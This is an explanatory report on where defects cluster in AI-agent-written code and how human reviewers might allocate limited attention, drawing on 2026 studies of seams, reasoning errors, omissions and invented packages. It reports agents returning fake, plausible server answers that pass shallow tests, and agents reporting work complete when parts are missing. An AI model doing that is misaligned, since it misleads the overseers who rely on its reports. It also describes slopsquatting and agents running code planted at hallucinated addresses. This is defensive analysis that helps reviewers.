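# Where errors cluster in AI-delegated work and how reviewers should allocate attention

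## Delegated work, its defects and the limits of review

Delegated work is work that an AI agent carries out over several steps with little human checking between them. An AI agent is a language model that can open files, edit them, run programs and choose its next step from the results. A person describes what they want, and the agent works for minutes or hours before returning a finished piece of software, a report or a spreadsheet. Most of the evidence about such work comes from software, because programmers keep a record of every edit. They group edits to a codebase into reviewable sets called changes. GitHub, a large code-hosting site, calls a change a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026.

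Someone has to decide whether to accept delegated work, and some of it contains defects. A defect is anything in the delivered work that someone would have to correct, whether or not it has caused harm yet. One hypothesis is that defects cluster at seams, the places where two parts must agree, such as a function and the code that calls it, or a file and the program that reads it. A competing hypothesis is that they cluster inside individual parts, in the reasoning. A reviewer would compare parts with each other if the first is right, and follow the logic of a single part if the second is.

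### One feature, four defects

Suppose a public library asks an agent to add late fees to its website. The site should charge 20 cents a day for an overdue book, with the first three days free. It should also show members what they owe on their account page and let librarians waive a fee. The work involves a database to store the fees, a server program to calculate them, and a web page to display them. The agent edits 400 lines in nine files and reports that the feature is complete.

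A member with a book 15 days late opens the account page and sees a fee of $300.00. The server sent the fee in cents, as the number 300, and the page displayed that number as dollars. This is an interface mismatch, a defect in which each side of a seam looks right alone but the two disagree. Programmers often store money in whole cents, and it is normal for a page to show dollars. But the two sides of a seam must agree on a contract, which covers names, types, formats, units and meaning. Here both sides use the name "fee" and treat it as a number, but they use different units.

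Even $3.00 would have been wrong, because the first three days are free and the member owes $2.40 for the other 12. The agent's code checks whether three days have passed and then bills for all 15. Every name and format in that code is correct, so this is a reasoning error, meaning a wrong algorithm, condition, calculation or inference inside one part.

The code that fills the database calls a function named "daysOverdue" in the library's existing date module, but the module has no such function. This is a hallucinated reference, a mention of something that does not exist. Packages, settings, files and citations can also be hallucinated. The name is sensible, so a reader who does not know the date module by heart will miss the error.

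Finally, librarians can't waive a fee, because the agent never built a way to do it. An omission is something that was requested, or was there before, and is missing from the result. If the agent had rewritten the account page and lost the button for renewing a loan, that would also be an omission. A reviewer could read all 400 lines with perfect attention and still miss the fee defect, because it shows up only when someone compares the work with the request.

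These categories overlap. The call to "daysOverdue" is a hallucinated reference, but it also occurs at a seam, between a caller and the function it tries to call. Any figure for defects at seams therefore depends on whether it includes such calls or only mismatches between two parts that both exist.

### From the compiler to use

A change normally passes through several checks before anyone relies on it. One is the compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run. If the library's server uses a language such as Java, which checks names in advance, the compiler stops the call to "daysOverdue" within seconds. In Python the same call would fail only when that line ran. Recall is the share of real defects a check finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are real defects. A Java compiler has very high recall and precision for calls to missing functions, but its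 recall for the other three defects is zero. It cannot compare the server with the page, since the page is a separate program in another language.

A test runs part of the code and compares the result with an expected one. Suppose the agent wrote tests along with the feature. One gives the server a book 15 days late and expects 300, because the agent misread the rule about free days in the same way when writing the code and the test. Another gives the page the number 3 and expects "$3.00". Both pass. A test that ran the server and the page together would have failed if a person had worked out the expected $2.40 from the request. Nobody wrote a test for the missing waiver, so no test fails over it.

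A colleague, or increasingly another AI system, then reviews the change and either accepts it or sends it back with comments. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how a change at the company typically goes through peer review, automated tests and a staged rollout, which exposes the new version to gradually more of the system. Engineers then watch logs and other measurements so that they can withdraw the change quickly. Review is also the main way engineers at Meta coordinate their work in one very large shared codebase.

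An escaped defect is one that passes every check and review and reaches use. If the library's two wrong amounts escaped, one would be noticed much sooner than the other. The first member to see a $300 fee will call the library. If the library then corrects only the unit, the page will show $3.00, which looks reasonable, and members may overpay by 60 cents for years.

### More code than people can read

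A company can buy more machines to run compilers and tests, but code review also takes people's time. Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, the number of significant lines of code in each change merged by a human grew by 105.9% in a year. Changes per developer per month grew by 51%, and agentic AI accounted for more than 80% of that increase. Together, these figures imply roughly 3.1 times as many lines per developer as a year earlier, though this estimate is rough because the first figure covers only changes that humans merged. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Meta has since built RADAR, a system that approves some low-risk changes without human review.

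Meta is one company with unusual tools, but *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers hundreds of firms, using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. Because firms adopted AI coding agents at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare adopters with firms that had not yet adopted, before and after each adoption date. The comparison assumes that the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by arguing that security approval, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with growth.

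Their sample and estimates have changed between versions, and figures from several versions are in circulation. Jellyfish described a preliminary version with 500 companies and 100,000 engineers. The August 2026 version covered 718 firms and is the source of the often-repeated 49% rise in review time, which the French developer site Developpez.com reported in *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code, mais pas davantage*. The November figures below are taken from Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

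| After a firm adopts AI coding agents | August 2026 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the sample | 718 | 655 |
| Period | January 2021 to March 2026 | January 2021 to August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished work (resolved issues) | small rise, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% |

The effect sizes are evidently not settled, but in both columns code grows much more than finished work, and review gets slower. In the November version, the wait for a reviewer grew by 59.9%, active review time by 58.5%, and comments per change by 38.6%. Firms shifted effort to match, and Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labor fell by 22.7% while review labor rose by 43.4%. Hiring more reviewers would help less than one might think, because in 82.8% of reviews the reviewer already knew the code,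 and that knowledge takes time to build. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI reviewers, humans still did most of the reviewing.

Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff takes this as a sign that review is coping with a heavy load, and had to withdraw an earlier claim that most teams were now approving changes without really reading them. That seems a fair reading of these firms, but Woodruff also points out that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports is very different from a count of outages.

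*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds a similar loss between code written and software released. It estimates that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how readily one can replace the other, is 0.25. A value so far below 1 means that extra AI output adds little without more human effort.

The evidence that review becomes slower and more careful is less clear outside the Jellyfish firms. The analytics vendor Faros AI compared periods of low and high AI adoption among 22,000 developers. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, the median time in review was 441.5% higher in the high-adoption periods, but pull requests merged without review were up 31.3%. These are a vendor's figures, and the comparison is cruder than Chen and Stratton's. Longer review times and more unreviewed merges are compatible, though, because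 a team with a long queue has a reason to merge some changes without review.

In open-source projects, where much of the reviewing is voluntary, code now gets less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked public repositories for AI research and development and found roughly half as many review comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. Pull requests with no detected use of AI got a review about 80% of the time, compared with less than 30% for those from accounts that automatically submit large numbers of pull requests.

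Agents may not be responsible for all of this. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) reports that among 669 developers in 103 repositories, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. Reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, so adoption within a project does not explain the change.

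Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend. In their sample of public projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had set the agent going, while 21.5% of human-written ones had a single such reader. Agent work therefore gets more independent review than human work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

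Some firms have put many more hours into review and accepted the delay, while many open-source projects give each line less attention than before. The evidence therefore does not support the blanket claim that people have stopped reading what agents write. But neither group has enough time to review every line of a tripled output as closely as it did before.

### Where defects gathered before AI

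Researchers studied where defects occur for decades before AI agents wrote code. Basili and Perricone (1984), in *Software Errors and Complexity*, studied a system of about 90,000 lines, mostly in Fortran, and classed 39% of its errors as interface errors, the largest group. Perry and Evangelist, in *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults* (1985) and a 1987 update, put the share in another large system at about two thirds. Part of the gap arises because Perry and Evangelist used a broad definition that included inadequate error handling and disagreements over what a component should do. Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative Analysis of Faults and Failures in a Complex Software System*, found that about 20% of the modules, or separate units, of an Ericsson telephone switching system held some 60% of the faults that testers found before release. Faults that surfaced in use were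 also concentrated in a few modules, but mostly different ones, so having many known defects was a poor sign of which modules would fail in use. People wrote all of this code, and Fortran compilers of the early 1980s missed many mismatches between separately compiled parts that a modern type checker would catch. The old interface error shares are a reason to take interfaces seriously, but they are weak evidence about what an agent gets wrong today, and weaker still about which defects remain after today's checks.

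### The reviewer's question

The library's reviewer has perhaps ten minutes for 400 lines. Even if agents often invent functions, time spent confirming that every function exists is wasted if the compiler has already done it. No automated check has tested the few lines of the free-days rule against the request. Residual risk, the expected loss that remains in a part after the automated checks have run, should therefore guide the reading. It depends on how likely a defect still is and how much harm it would do if it escaped. Even if most of an agent's defects occur at seams, the seams could need little human time if automated checks catch nearly all of them. They could also need most of the reviewer's time if the surviving mismatches are like the one between cents and dollars, where the names and types match on both sides.

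## What kinds of defect turn up in AI-written code

*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest catalogue of defects in AI-written code. It draws on developers' complaints in the histories of public software projects, in conversations with ChatGPT, and in interviews. It sorts these into 87 types of issue, 50 of which no earlier taxonomy had listed. The earlier taxonomies came from benchmark exercises, mostly short ones, with little surrounding code for the new code to conflict with.

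### What developers complain about

Tufano and colleagues searched public GitHub commits from January 2022 to October 2025. A commit is a saved set of edits with a short message from the developer. They looked for messages that contained a word for fixing, a word for a problem, a phrase such as "caused by", and the name of an AI tool, as in "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". The search returned 914 commits. Removing 485 false matches, 131 commits that were no longer online and 68 duplicates left 230 in which a developer was clearly repairing AI-written code. At the start of this period, Copilot mostly completed lines and functions as people typed, so some of this material predates delegated work.

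The study collected 6,491 ChatGPT chats that developers had linked to on GitHub. It kept 299 that included code, had 2 to 19 exchanges (one message and its reply), and contained a reply with a phrase such as "I apologize" or "You're right!". Of the 1,863 exchanges, 453 concerned a real mistake in the code. Interviews with 17 practitioners and three researchers added 185 passages about particular problems.

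Functional correctness is the largest category, with 38.8% of instances. It covers code that does the wrong thing or only part of what the developer asked for. Build, compilation and static errors, such as broken syntax and calls to functions that do not exist, make up about 25%. Poor structure and readability account for 11.8%. The rest are problems with configuration (6.1%), performance (4.2%), tests (4.0%), documentation (3.6%) and the user interface.

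Many of the cases are ordinary. Copilot sorted the options in a poll alphabetically "for no reason", as the developer put it. Another developer found a call to "selectRelevantChunks" where the task needed "selectChunks", though both functions exist. In a third project, Copilot updated a script to download a newer version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but invented the checksum used to verify the file, so the script would have downloaded the correct file and then rejected it. In a chat about an F# program, ChatGPT extended the code to more data types but dropped methods that the developer had earlier asked it to add.

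Tufano and colleagues also recorded causes where they could. They traced 116 issues to the model, most often because it lost track of a long conversation (28), called invented functions (27) or ignored an instruction (24). They traced another 70, more than a third of the issues with a known cause, to the request, including 43 where the developer had left the requirements incomplete. A reviewer won't find these 70 issues by checking the code against the request, because the code will match it.

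### Seams against reasoning

This table regroups the defect counts from Tufano and colleagues to examine whether defects occur at seams, a question they did not address. Some categories could reasonably be grouped differently. API usage means choosing the wrong function from a library or service, or calling the right one with the wrong inputs.

| Category | Commits | Chat exchanges | Interviews | Total |
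|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and interfaces | 19 | 67 | 7 | 93 |
| API usage | 24 | 40 | 9 | 73 |
| Configuration and infrastructure | 23 | 19 | 7 | 49 |
| File paths | 6 | 23 | 0 | 29 |
| Input and output formats | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Identifier references | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All seam categories | 76 | 154 | 27 | 257 |
| Algorithm design | 7 | 54 | 10 | 71 |
| Control flow and logic | 27 | 30 | 8 | 65 |
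| Text patterns and parsing | 1 | 14 | 0 | 15 |
| Computation | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Concurrency (timing of parallel work) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| All reasoning categories | 45 | 100 | 21 | 166 |

On this grouping, seams account for about 32% of all instances and reasoning for about 20%. Seams lead in all three sources.

The table's numbers are slightly uncertain, but not by enough to move any share by more than about a percentage point. They come from the paper's figure, which lists 93 instances for names, 29 for paths and 49 for configuration. The paper's text gives 94, 31 and 51, which would make the seam total 262. The text also puts build errors at 25.2% of instances, against 24.8% in the figure. The percentages correspond to a total of about 810 instances, but subtracting the 33 items that nobody could classify from the confirmed items leaves 835. Adding up subcategories also counts a few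 items twice, because an item can have two labels.

How the seam group is defined matters far more. Configuration may not belong in it, because although a wrong setting is a mismatch between a program and its environment, it is rarely what people mean by an interface problem. API usage is also doubtful, because someone who picks the wrong function may have misunderstood the task. A stricter reader might also leave out hallucinated references, as the last row below does.

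| What counts as a seam defect | Instances | Share of about 810 | For each reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six categories | 257 | 32% | 1.5 |
| Without configuration | 208 | 26% | 1.3 |
| Without API usage | 184 | 23% | 1.1 |
| Without either | 135 | 17% | 0.8 |
| Only API usage and input or output formats | 82 | 10% | 0.5 |

Seam defects still lead if either doubtful category is excluded, but not if both are. Under the strictest definition, reasoning errors are twice as common as seam defects.

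Some defects in the reasoning group may also belong elsewhere. Of its 65 control-flow errors, 44 are failures to handle an unusual case. In one of these, the program crashed because the code expected a list called "items" in incoming data that had no such list. That is a mismatch between code and the data it receives, so it could equally count as a seam defect. If all 44 were reclassified this way, seam defects would outnumber reasoning defects 301 to 122. Even trained readers disagree about much broader categories than these. When two of the researchers independently labeled the same commit, their labels fell under the same one of eight top-level categories in only 65% of cases, and they settled the rest with two colleagues.

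Seam defects are common in this material, and probably at least as common as reasoning errors, but the claim that defects cluster at the seams depends heavily on which defects are counted as seam defects. Almost half of the instances belong to neither group, including 86 syntax and type errors, 49 missing or deleted features, and about 95 complaints about structure and readability.

### What each filter lets through

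The distribution also depends on which checks a defect has already passed. Chat exchanges show code soon after ChatGPT produced it, often when the developer first tries to run it, while fixing commits usually show code that a developer had already accepted. The same kinds of defect turn up in both, but in very different proportions.

| Kind of defect | Chat exchanges (of 453) | Fixing commits (of 230) |
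|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm or strategy | 54 (11.9%) | 7 (3.0%) |
| Function or attribute that does not exist | 47 (10.4%) | 15 (6.5%) |
| Missing or deleted feature | 29 (6.4%) | 10 (4.3%) |
| Wrong path or missing file | 23 (5.1%) | 6 (2.6%) |
| Wrong parameters in a call | 12 (2.6%) | 16 (7.0%) |
| Wrong condition | 4 (0.9%) | 11 (4.8%) |
| Wrong arithmetic | 1 (0.2%) | 7 (3.0%) |

Algorithm errors fall most steeply, from 54 to 7. Tufano and colleagues suggest that developers rarely commit code whose overall logic is visibly wrong, and that project histories may therefore understate failures of high-level reasoning. In their interviews, 45% of participants brought up such failures.

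But wrong conditions and wrong arithmetic, which are also reasoning errors, make up a larger share of the commits than of the chats. Seam defects split too, with nonexistent functions and files becoming rarer and wrong parameters more common. The shrinking categories seem to be the ones a developer notices on the first run, because the program crashes or the result is plainly useless. The growing ones are small, local errors in code that mostly works. For a reviewer who sees code only after its developer has tried it, whether an error shows on the first run may be a more useful distinction than whether it is a seam or reasoning error.

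The comparison is rough. All the chats are with ChatGPT, while the search for commits covered 17 AI tools, and people may use chatbots and in-editor tools for different tasks. Several counts are also very small.

These figures also don't measure how often AI-written code is wrong. The 453 mistakes in 1,863 exchanges are not a 24% error rate, because Tufano and colleagues selected those conversations for containing apologies. A defect enters the commit sample only if somebody notices it, fixes it and attributes it in writing to an AI tool. An unnoticed defect, such as the one that overcharges library members by 60 cents for years, would appear in neither sample. Tufano and colleagues tested their selection by reading 30 chats without an apology and 30 that were too long for the main sample. Two of the chats without an apology and 21 of the long ones contained relevant issues, all of which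 fitted the existing categories. This is good evidence that the list of categories is nearly complete, but much weaker evidence that the proportions are right.

The wider literature doesn't settle the matter. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025, since extended to June 2026) reviewed 126 studies and found that functional and stability bugs were the most frequently reported. It attributes a substantial share of these to hallucination. "Functional" and "stability" describe how a program fails, and either a seam defect or a reasoning error can cause a wrong answer or a crash. The paper also describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers that is more helpful here. They found syntax errors the easiest to fix, and misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases the hardest to diagnose. If defects that are hard to diagnose also take longer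 to find, a count of known defects will understate them.

### Rejected, merged and reverted changes

The rejection, merging and reversal of agents' pull requests show the effects of later filters. Three studies from 2026 examine these outcomes, each starting from about 33,600 pull requests by the same five agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code). The studies appear to share most of their data, so agreement between them is weaker support than agreement between independent datasets would be.

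*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) reports that projects merged 71% of these pull requests. The merge rate was highest for documentation (84%) and lowest for performance improvements (55%) and bug fixes (64%). Ehsani and colleagues then sampled 600 unmerged pull requests and found a reason for the 562 that were still online.

| Why the pull request failed | Number |
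|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed it in any meaningful way | 228 |
| It duplicated other work | 142 |
| The project did not want it, or it was unsuitable in some other way | 46 |
| It failed automated builds or tests | 99 |
| The implementation was incorrect | 19 |
| The implementation was incomplete | 15 |
| The agent did not follow reviewers' instructions, or there was a licensing problem | 13 |

Only 133 of the 562 rejected pull requests failed because of the code itself, so rejection is a poor measure of whether a pull request is defective. Of those 133, 99 failed automated checks, about three times as many as were rejected for incorrect and incomplete implementations combined. A failed test can come from a misspelled name or a bad calculation, and the categories do not distinguish the two. Some of the 99 probably also had further defects that nobody looked for once the tests had failed.

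Merged code also has problems. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, examined 1,210 merged bug fixes in Python projects. They ran SonarQube on each project before and after the merge. SonarQube is a static analysis tool, which looks for known problem patterns in code without running it. About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one new issue. Of the 1,190 new issues, 1,059 were "code smells", signs of poor structure such as repeated text or overly complicated functions. Another 83 were places that need a security check, and 48 were bugs.

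Most of the difference in issue counts between agents came from the size of their changes. Cursor's fixes introduced an average of 8.3 issues each and Codex's 0.5. When Cynthia and colleagues divided the issues by the number of changed lines, the differences largely disappeared and were no longer statistically significant, although Cursor's median stayed somewhat higher. A reviewer choosing between two of these fixes probably learns more from their length than from the agent's name, but with only 15 fixes from Claude Code and 40 from Cursor, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

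Calls with the wrong number of arguments, an interface mismatch, make up 23 of the 48 bugs. This supports the seam hypothesis less strongly than the count suggests, because 16 of the 23 came from Claude Code, and only eight of its fixes had any issues. One or two bad changes could explain most of the total. The list also includes only bugs that SonarQube can detect. It can count the arguments in a call, but it cannot determine that a library's late fee should start on the fourth day. A list of bugs from static analysis will therefore lean towards seams even if most of the remaining defects are in the reasoning.

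Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick*, found that 2.66% of 33,580 agent-written pull requests contained at least one reverting commit, which cancels earlier edits. The share ranged from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. They read 500 of these reverts and sorted them by cause. The most common were unintended side effects and overengineering (22.33%), functional incorrectness (22.13%), poor code quality (17.71%), and problems with dependencies, the outside packages that a program relies on (12.47%).

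Oukay and colleagues conclude that agents struggle more with scope and context than with purely functional defects. The best support for this is that side effects, code quality and dependencies together account for 52.5% of the reverts, more than twice the share of functional incorrectness. The order of the top two causes doesn't support it, because they differ by only about one revert. A side effect is also often wrong behavior in another part of the program, so it may well be a seam defect. Overengineering is not a seam defect, and the combined category doesn't show how many there are of each.

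Reverts are also a selective sample. A developer who finds one wrong condition will normally correct that line, and will revert the whole change only if it is too large or tangled to repair. Reverts should therefore contain more overgrown changes and fewer logic errors than Tufano and colleagues' fixing commits. Each of these studies covers a single stage in the life of a change. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, point out that a successful merge does not show whether code will need repairs later, and they track agent and human contributions over time in 182 repositories.

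### Missing parts and fake ones

Tufano and colleagues counted 49 omissions, a fairly small category, although half of their interviewees had come across them. Omissions are much more prominent when an agent builds something from scratch. In *FullStack-Agent*, Lu, Ren and colleagues (2026) had six agent systems create whole websites from 101 written instructions and tested the pages, the server and the database separately. All six systems ran on Qwen3-Coder, a family of open models from 2025. Lu and colleagues then inspected a sample of 300 failures, 50 from each system.

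On the server side, 33.3% of the failures came from functions that the agent never built. In another 34.3%, the server returned a plausible but fake answer without reading or saving anything in the database. In the rest, the server did not start or could not connect to the database. In the database tests, 46.7% of the failures came from empty databases. On the pages, 29.7% of the failures came from missing functions and 23.7% from buttons or other components that did not respond properly. Another 17.1% came from failures to fetch data from the server or references to missing files and modules.

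The fake answers are the most troubling result for a reviewer because they can pass a shallow test. The instructions for five of the six systems explicitly forbade made-up data and required every data operation to use the database. WebGen-Agent, one of the five, passed 67.2% of the server tests when the judge looked only at the server's answers, but only 39.6% when the judge also checked the database's log for matching activity. In more than a quarter of the tests, then, the answer looked right but the required work had not taken place. Lu and colleagues' own system, which includes special debugging tools, had a much smaller drop, from 83.4% to 77.8%.

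A fake answer is an omission, because the code that should produce the real answer is missing. But the names match, the format is correct and the page displays the result, so someone who checks only that the parts agree would approve it. Lu and colleagues' categories describe what failed but not why, so they can't show whether reasoning errors were rare on these sites. An unresponsive button, for example, could be caused by a wrong name or a wrong condition.

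### Whether stronger models shift the mix

Most of this evidence comes from models that have since been replaced, so it matters whether the mix of defects changes as models improve. *ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer. It has 224 tasks in which an agent must add a missing function to the server side of a real open-source project. In 92 of them, the agent must also write the setup files needed to start the service on a clean machine. The benchmark then starts the service and sends it real requests.

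Yang and colleagues classified the failures of three models. The small Qwen3-8B solved 8.3% of the tasks, the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B solved 43.1%, and GPT-5 solved 49.4%. Missing files or directories caused 76 failures for Qwen3-8B but only 19 for GPT-5. Logic errors were the prominent type for the two larger models, causing 49 failures for Qwen3-Coder-480B and 30 for GPT-5. Yang and colleagues infer that as models improve, their failures shift from low-level details to high-level reasoning.

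Yang and colleagues' definition of a logic error is too broad to fully support that conclusion. It covers any case where the service runs but behaves incorrectly, and it explicitly includes responses whose structure or data types do not match what the other side expects. The library's $300 fee would count as a logic error under this definition, although it is an interface mismatch. The shift they observed is from defects that stop a program from running to defects that do not.

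Part of it also follows from the order in which errors appear. A service that never starts can't give a wrong answer, so a weak model's setup errors hide its logic errors. The 92 tasks with setup files show this fairly well. Qwen3-8B got the service to start in fewer than 20% of them. GPT-5 did so in fewer than half, but passed the tests in more than 80% of the cases where the service ran. It therefore failed at setup in at least half of the tasks and because of faulty behavior in less than a tenth. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model in the benchmark, started the service in about 78% of the tasks and passed the tests in about 80% of those, so it failed at setup in roughly 22% of the tasks and because of faulty behavior in roughly 16%. Sonnet 4.5 was no more reliable than GPT-5 once the service was running, and logic errors made up a larger share of its failures because it had far fewer setup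 failures.

The stronger agents may have removed these defects by testing and revising their code over more turns. Sonnet 4.5 averaged more than 60 turns per task, and Qwen3-8B only about ten. Across all the models, the number of turns correlated strongly with success (r = 0.87). Running code, reading the error message and trying again works best on defects that produce an error message, such as a missing file. It works less well on defects that don't, such as a fee in the wrong unit, a misread rule about free days or a waiver that nobody built.

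All the models in ABC-Bench date from 2025, and neither Tufano and colleagues' commits nor Lu and colleagues' websites cover the models of late 2026. The best guess is that the shift has continued, so that the agents now in use produce fewer programs that fail to start, and a higher proportion of their defects raise no error when the code runs. Reasoning errors, omissions and interface mismatches like the one between cents and dollars would then make up a larger share of the defects that reach reviewers.

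## Wrong names, invented packages and broken contracts between files

Even an agent working alone can write incompatible parts of a program. It sees only some of the project's files and guesses the rest from what is usual in similar projects. In the finished code, the names it guessed look no different from those it checked.

### From a gap to a plausible name

The library's agent needs to calculate how many days a book is overdue. It searches for files about loans, opens four of them, and finds that each one imports the date module, but it does not open the module itself. A language model writes by producing likely continuations of the text so far, and "daysOverdue" is a likely name for a function that counts overdue days, so the agent writes a call to it. The call looks right because a sensible programmer might have picked that name, which is also why the model produced it. If the agent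 rereads the file later, the call will look like evidence that the function exists.

Borghoff, Minas and Schopp (2025), in *Learning to Code with Context*, connected six open models to the code of a Battleship game from a university programming course and gave them tools for finding a file, opening it and listing its functions. In response to the first prompt, the models often identified the right class (a unit of code that groups data with functions) but invented its contents. After the researchers told them to open the file, the models corrected the code and did not invent contents again. The study was small, with one run per setup, but it suggests a quick check for reviewers. If the agent's log doesn't show that it opened the file that defines a function, its call to that function may be a guess.

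An error message doesn't always lead to a fix, because it may show that a name is wrong without showing the right one. In one conversation that Tufano and colleagues read, ChatGPT called "getElement" on a type that has no such function. When the developer reported the error, ChatGPT offered several fixes that failed in similar ways and, after a few exchanges, returned to a version with the original problem.

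A call to a real but wrong function is harder to catch than a call to an invented one, because the function exists. The developer who found "selectRelevantChunks" in place of "selectChunks" had noticed something odd about the call during review, but thought that Copilot had the type wrong. Values can also come from the wrong library. ChatGPT once tested for the Caps Lock key with the code 20, which is correct in Windows, but the Python library in that program uses 20 for the letter T. A type checker, which verifies that each value is of the kind the code expects, would accept the number 20. To find the error, a reviewer would have to know the library's key codes or run the program and press Caps Lock.

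### Invented packages

A package is a bundle of reusable code that developers install by name from a registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A call to an invented function fails until someone corrects it, but if an agent invents a package, an attacker can publish code under that name. The next developer or agent to install the package will run the attacker's code. This attack, called slopsquatting, is possible because anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads.

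*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gives the most recent rates of invented packages. It repeats a study by Spracklen and colleagues, who collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models from 2023 and 2024. They found that 5.2% of package mentions by commercial models, and 21.7% of those by open models, referred to packages that did not exist. In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts, almost 40,000 in all, to five newer models, and in November checked the package names against the live registries. The rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, with the open model DeepSeek V3.2 at 4.8%. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of all answers contained at least one invented package. The best model in the earlier study was already at 3.59%, so the main change is that a leading open model now performs about as well as the commercial ones.

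Earlier versions of Churilov's paper overstated the rates, putting them as high as 6.1%, partly because they counted correct code as wrong. For example, Python programs import the package PyYAML as "yaml", and a simple comparison of names will mistake this for an invented package. Removing such cases and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

These rates come from single answers by models that could not look anything up, and none of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can choose another, but it gets no such error once someone has registered the name.

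Attackers benefit when models repeat each other's mistakes. All five models invented the same 104 names, 54 of which are one character away from a real package. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for six months, but this had no visible effect on registrations. People registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. The groups were so small that only a large increase would have shown up. At least one of the new packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

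An invented package name can spread without an attacker. In January 2026 the security researcher Charlie Eriksen registered "react-codeshift" on npm, where no package of that name had ever existed. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* reports that 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for AI agents to install it, and that the empty package soon had downloads. According to Aikido, the security company where Eriksen works, the name merges those of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. It first appeared in a set of 47 AI-written "skills", which are instruction files for agents, and people copied and translated the files without checking the command.

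Agents also invent addresses of code repositories. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports 1,300 runs involving one open-source project, in which most of the models usually produced the same wrong address. In a later test on coding assistants, agents ran code planted at such an address without raising any concern.

It is less clear how often criminals already exploit invented names. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, describes a campaign that put almost 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours, under names that a model might invent. But such names also deceive people, so the names alone don't show that any model had suggested them.

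The reviewer has to check that a package does what the task needs, not only that it exists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small local models were already on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes of real ones. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives a harmless example. When asked for a tool to extract tables from PDF files, a model may suggest "tabula", which exists but formats text tables and has had no release since 2012. The right package is "tabula-py".

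### Fields, settings and values

Two files written by the same agent can use different names for the same field, which is a named item in a record. Suppose the library's Python server sends the fee as "amount_due", while the JavaScript page reads "amountDue". Each name follows the usual style of its language. When a program reads a missing field, JavaScript supplies the value "undefined" instead of stopping, so the member sees a blank or a nonsensical amount. The same thing happens if the agent renames the field in the server late in its work and leaves the old name in the page.

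Outdated code can make a model follow an old contract when it otherwise would not have. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 17 functions whose argument lists had recently changed, drawn from five Python projects. They asked two small models to write code that called each function, and varied which version of the function's definition the models saw.

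| What the model saw | Calls in the outdated form (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Current definition | 0 for both models |
| Old definition | 15 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 13 for GPT-4.1 mini |
| No definition | 0 for both models |

Without any definition, the models also almost never wrote a correct call, but they made other kinds of errors. With both definitions, they made far fewer outdated calls than with the old one alone. Weng and colleagues told the models to rely on the code they received and did not reveal its age, so 15 of 17 is close to a worst case, not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. They tested changed arguments rather than renamed fields, but a renamed field leaves the same kind of evidence in old documentation, a stale search index, or a file that the agent read before editing it.

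Programs keep passwords, server addresses and similar settings outside the code. An agent may write a line that reads a setting called "PAYMENT_KEY" and never add that setting to the project's configuration. Agents can make such omissions even when they have the information they need. In the Battleship study, adding a music switch to the menu also required adding its label to a separate text file. The models left out the label in almost every run, although the logs showed that the assistant had retrieved the relevant material. Borghoff and colleagues call this a gap between retrieval and action, and giving an agent more files to read will not necessarily close it.

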